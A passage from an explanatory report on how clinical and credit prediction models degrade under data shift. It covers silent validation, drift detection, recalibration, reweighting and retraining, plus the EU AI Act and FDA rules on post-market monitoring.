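Nobody can check the first two assumptions from the available data. When Ulichney and Coston broke either of them in a simulation, every method they compared became increasingly biased. The second is especially doubtful for tabular data, where Liu and colleagues found that the large drops in accuracy usually came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. So it makes sense to reject a model when its estimate is bad, but a good estimate is only a weak reason to trust it.

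The next step is to run the model on local patients without showing clinicians its predictions, as the Boston team did with Epic's sepsis model, and compare the predictions with the patients' outcomes. This needs no assumption about concept shift, because the outcomes are local. Running the model on the live data feed instead of stored records also reveals inputs that arrive late. Selective labels remain a problem, because the hospital learns some outcomes only for the patients its doctors test.

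The main cost of a silent run is time. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

patients who have the disease. If 4% of patients have it, that means following about 6,000 people. Measuring sensitivity equally well in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take about 60,000. A small hospital can realistically detect only large failures this way, at least for rare diseases.

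### During use

A model's inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available as soon as it runs. A hospital can compare each month's patients with the training sample and flag differences larger than chance would explain.

Many of these alarms don't matter. Suppose the standard deviation of patients' ages is 20 years. With 100,000 patients in each of two samples, a difference of 0.3 years in average age is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect any model. Checking many inputs also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests 91 inputs at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, it should still expect four or five alarms.

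Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to find the shifts that harm a model's performance. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector compares the model's outputs for old and new patients instead of comparing each of the 91 inputs, so a change in an input that the model ignores raises no alarm. They chose this detector because it did best at finding artificial shifts, such as added noise.

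| What changed | Did the detector find a shift? | Some of the changes in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage | No | |
| One hospital changed how often it tested for BNP | Yes | −0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| The same hospital changed how often it tested for D-dimer, a sign of blood clots | Yes | −0.16 for digestive diseases, −0.11 for cancers |
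| A model from community hospitals moved to academic ones | Yes | −0.05 for people aged 65 or over, +0.07 for younger people |
| COVID-19 arrived | Not for the whole period, but yes in April 2020 | |

A change in how often doctors ordered other tests made a detectable difference, but a better troponin test did not. This fits Kopanitsa's finding that missing inputs are associated with poor calibration. The losses for individual disease groups are less certain than they look, because the stated margins seem to cover only differences between five training runs, not chance differences between patients.

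The detector doesn't use outcome data, so an alarm alone doesn't show whether a shift is harmful. To find out, Subasri and colleagues later checked the model's accuracy on the shifted data, and a hospital that gets an alarm has to do the same.

It also can't detect a pure concept shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine. Once most people are vaccinated, the model dangerously overestimates their risk. If vaccination isn't among the inputs, the inputs and predictions can look the same as before, even though fewer patients die.

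Outcomes take time to arrive. In Toronto it takes two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right, plus time for the hospital to record the result, and a lender may wait years. Early outcomes can also be misleading, because a borrower who defaults in the third month counts as a defaulter straight away, while one who repays everything counts as a success only when the loan ends. A lender that used every outcome known so far would therefore overestimate the default rate. It should compare only loans of the same age and count defaults up to the same month for each.

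Labels for images are delayed mostly because someone has to be paid to look at the images. A clinic can have specialists grade a random sample every few months, as the evaluators did in Tamil Nadu. It should decide in advance how large a drop in the model's score it will accept, then test whether the drop exceeds that amount. Testing only for a difference between the old and new scores would again flag trivial changes.

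A stable average error rate can hide a group for whom the model is failing. Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients, and then its error rate rises to 30% in a group that makes up a tenth of them and falls to 8% in everyone else. The average becomes $0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 8\% = 10.2\%$. With 500 patients a month, the average has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so nobody would notice the change. But the clinic would expect 15 errors among the group's 50 patients instead of five, which is easy to notice if someone checks that group separately.

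The hardest part of detecting a mismatch is often knowing which groups of patients to check. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes an eye-screening model that developers test on varied patients and cameras, but that a clinic then uses mostly with poor cameras or on one ethnic group. The clinic could detect this by tracking camera quality and ethnicity, but hospitals often don't record the characteristics that matter. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. At the 5% significance level, checking 20 groups every month produces about one false alarm a month when nothing is wrong.

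### Adjusting for prevalence

If the outcome has become rarer or more common and nothing else has changed, the deployer can correct the predictions without retraining. Suppose developers trained a model where 20% of patients had a disease, and a clinic uses it where 5% do. The model gives a patient a 40% risk, which is odds of 2 to 3. The odds of disease in the population were 1 to 4 and are now 1 to 19, so

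$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1/19}{1/4} \approx 0.14,$$

which is a probability of about 12%. Dividing every prediction by four would be wrong. For example, a prediction of 80% becomes 46%, not 20%.

The clinic may not know the new prevalence. It can estimate it from the share of patients the model flags, if sensitivity and specificity are the same as before:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - (1-\text{spec})}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

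If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flags 13.5% of patients at a clinic, the prevalence there is $(0.135 - 0.10)/0.70 = 5\%$. This is a simple version of a method by Lipton and colleagues that Asiaee and Aryan describe. Small errors in the assumed sensitivity or specificity can change the estimate substantially. If the true prevalence is 5% but the specificity at the clinic is really 88%, the model will flag 15.4% of patients, and the formula will give a prevalence of 7.7%.

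The adjustment assumes a pure prevalence shift. If the disease is rarer only because the clinic's patients are younger, the shift is a covariate shift and the original 40% was correct. Changing it to 12% could then deny someone treatment. If the unadjusted predictions already average about 5% at the clinic, which is easy to check, they don't need this adjustment.

### Weighting the old records

When the mix of groups changes, the deployer can refit the model with more weight on the groups that have become more common. In the earlier example, where a 90/10 mix became 40/60, each record from group A gets a weight of $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$, and each from group B gets $0.6/0.1 = 6$.

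This makes the averages right but also much noisier, because a few people now count for a great deal. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size. With 900 records from A and 100 from B,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.44^2 + 100 \times 6^2} \approx 265.$$

The 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 265 records drawn from the new population.

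Asiaee and Aryan show that a partial correction is usually better in a small sample. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the total weight that group B gets, so $\lambda$ is 0.1 with no correction and 0.6 with a full one. The value that minimises their bound on the expected error is

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma) \times 0.6 + \gamma \times 0.1,$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, group B gets half the weight. The weights are then 0.56 and 5, and the effective sample size rises to 360. $\gamma$ should be larger when there are few records from group B, or when a model that suits one group also suits the other. It approaches zero as the sample grows. A developer can choose it by trying several values and comparing the resulting models on held-out records, weighted to match the new population.

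The proof covers models with a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks. For those, Asiaee and Aryan cite work by Byrd and Lipton in which highly uneven weights worsened performance.

Weighting assumes that only the groups' proportions differ. If the relation between inputs and outcome for group B is different in the new place, the weights make the model follow the old relation more closely. They also magnify mistakes in the data, since a mislabelled record from group B counts six times. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the old records.

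If a single model can be right about both groups at once, weighting is unnecessary and only adds noise.

### Recalibration

Once a deployer has local outcomes, it can correct the predictions without knowing what caused the mismatch. The usual method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the local data:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

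Changing $a$ raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, and setting $b$ below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. The prevalence adjustment above is the special case where $b = 1$ and $a$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new population odds to the old.

Recalibration fits only two numbers, so it needs far less data than fitting a new model. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the harm at each threshold. Fitting only $a$ takes even less data but can't correct a model that underestimates risk for low-risk patients and overestimates it for high-risk ones. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin-cancer photographs, found a local correction with a single parameter unreliable.

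Recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged (as long as $b$ is positive), so it can't repair a low AUC. It can also make predictions worse for a group whose predictions were accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for everyone in two equally large groups, and then a new treatment halves the risk in one of them. The overall rate is now 15%, so recalibration lowers everyone's prediction to 15%. That is still too high for the treated group, whose risk is 10%, and is now too low for the other group, whose risk is still 20%.

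### Local retraining

Retraining on local records can change the ranking too. A developer can do this by *fine-tuning*, which means taking a model trained elsewhere and continuing to train it on local data. Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of their neural network, which left fewer numbers to learn from each hospital's patients.

In one study, the best source of training data depended on the hospital. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 for community hospitals, but the difference is too small to show which approach is better for them. As the model was fine-tuned on more data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at academic ones.

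They also found that updating the model when the detector raised an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow for late outcomes. Training for longer made the model overfit the new patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

The reported benefit during the pandemic is an AUC gain of 0.44 over a model that nobody updated. This figure is almost certainly wrong, and the real gain was probably much smaller. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the old model would have scored at most 0.56, but this type of model scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the disease groups the paper describes. The detector also hadn't found a shift over the pandemic period as a whole. The team seems to have chosen its settings on the same months it used to measure the gain, which would exaggerate the benefit.

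Local retraining assumes that recent outcomes predict future ones. It makes predictions worse if there are too few recent outcomes, if they come from an unusual month, or if doctors' responses to the model have already changed them. The benefit is also hard to measure. Epic, for example, changed its sepsis algorithm at the same time as it introduced local training, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

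### Robust training and causal features

Some methods try to make a model work in new places without any data from them. One common method minimises the error in the group where the model does worst, instead of the average error. Asiaee and Aryan describe it as an alternative when the new mix of groups is unknown. Other methods train on data from several hospitals and look for patterns that hold in all of them, or use only inputs that cause the outcome.

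Protecting the worst-off group can increase errors for other groups. In the earlier example, the ordinary model erred on 5% of group A and 25% of group B. Suppose robust training raises group A's error rate to 10% and lowers group B's to 18%.

| Share of group B | Ordinary model | Robust model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 10.8% |
| 42% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 60% | 17% | 14.8% |

The robust model has the lower average error only if group B makes up more than about 42% of the people it serves. If group B makes up only 10%, a developer might still prefer the robust model for fairness, despite its higher average error, because a 25% error rate in one group could be unacceptable whatever the average is.

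In experiments, elaborate methods often fail to beat plain training, which minimises the average error on all the data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is a well-known criticism of such methods. Subasri and colleagues cite it and add that the methods have had limited success on hospital records. Wang, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for tables of records in a newer comparison of 45 methods. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, restricting the inputs to causal ones made predictions worse.

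These results make sense if the methods protect against the wrong change. Patterns that hold in five hospitals may still fail in a sixth that differs in some other way. The benchmarks don't rule out that a robust method would help against a particular shift a developer expects. But a developer who doesn't know what will change should probably focus on collecting local outcomes or recording a missing variable, such as education in the employment model.

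### What the law requires in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The current text of the data rule, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires datasets to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Datasets must also take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires.

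This rule would cover a provider that trains a model on Boston's patients and sells it for use in Indianapolis. It applies less directly to a hospital that uses the model on patients the provider never considered, because the rule compares the data with the *intended* population.

Monitoring after sale can fill part of that gap. Article 72 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. The Act sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose.

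Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for the listed uses |
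| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The postponement covers the classification of systems as high-risk and the data rule, but not the chapter on monitoring. That chapter probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because under it providers must check high-risk systems against requirements that don't yet apply. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit some duties, including the data rule, where the law governing the product protects people at least as well.

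Systems not intended for public authorities are exempt if they were on the market before the relevant date and their design hasn't changed significantly since. A provider could therefore avoid the new duties by not updating an old model, but models go out of date when they aren't updated.

The 2026 law already lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as a person's race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet strict conditions, such as deleting the data afterwards. A hospital could use this data to check a model's errors in groups it couldn't otherwise identify, but the law doesn't require users to run such checks.

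According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the AI Act also lets a provider make changes without a new assessment if it described them in its first one, but it is unclear how detailed the description has to be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that an update to a medical device may count as a significant change under the separate EU law on devices. Manufacturers often sell models that never change to avoid the cost of a new assessment. The proposed reform would allow planned updates under the device law too.

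### What the US regulator requires

In the United States, a change to an approved device generally needs a new submission to the FDA. The main exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is the *predetermined change control plan*. If a manufacturer submits one with its original application, it needs no further submission for changes that follow the plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

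The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such a plan doesn't give blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself or to be put to new uses.

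*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a planned update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The developers retrained it under a plan the FDA had authorised. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers had to check that it did no worse in subgroups. A check like this could catch an update that improves average performance but does worse for one group.

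Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, describes a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. The study's data don't show why. One possible reason is that manufacturers can plan only for changes they foresee, such as a new scanner or a yearly retraining.

MedTech Dive quotes Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, as saying that developers must train AI devices on data that reflect the intended population and should also validate them in that population. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA advised that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan to detect changes in performance after sale, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Tarver has said the agency intends to issue a final version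 of the guidance.

The FDA's adverse event database is a poor substitute for such a plan. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, points out that a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and most of their models don't change after authorisation.
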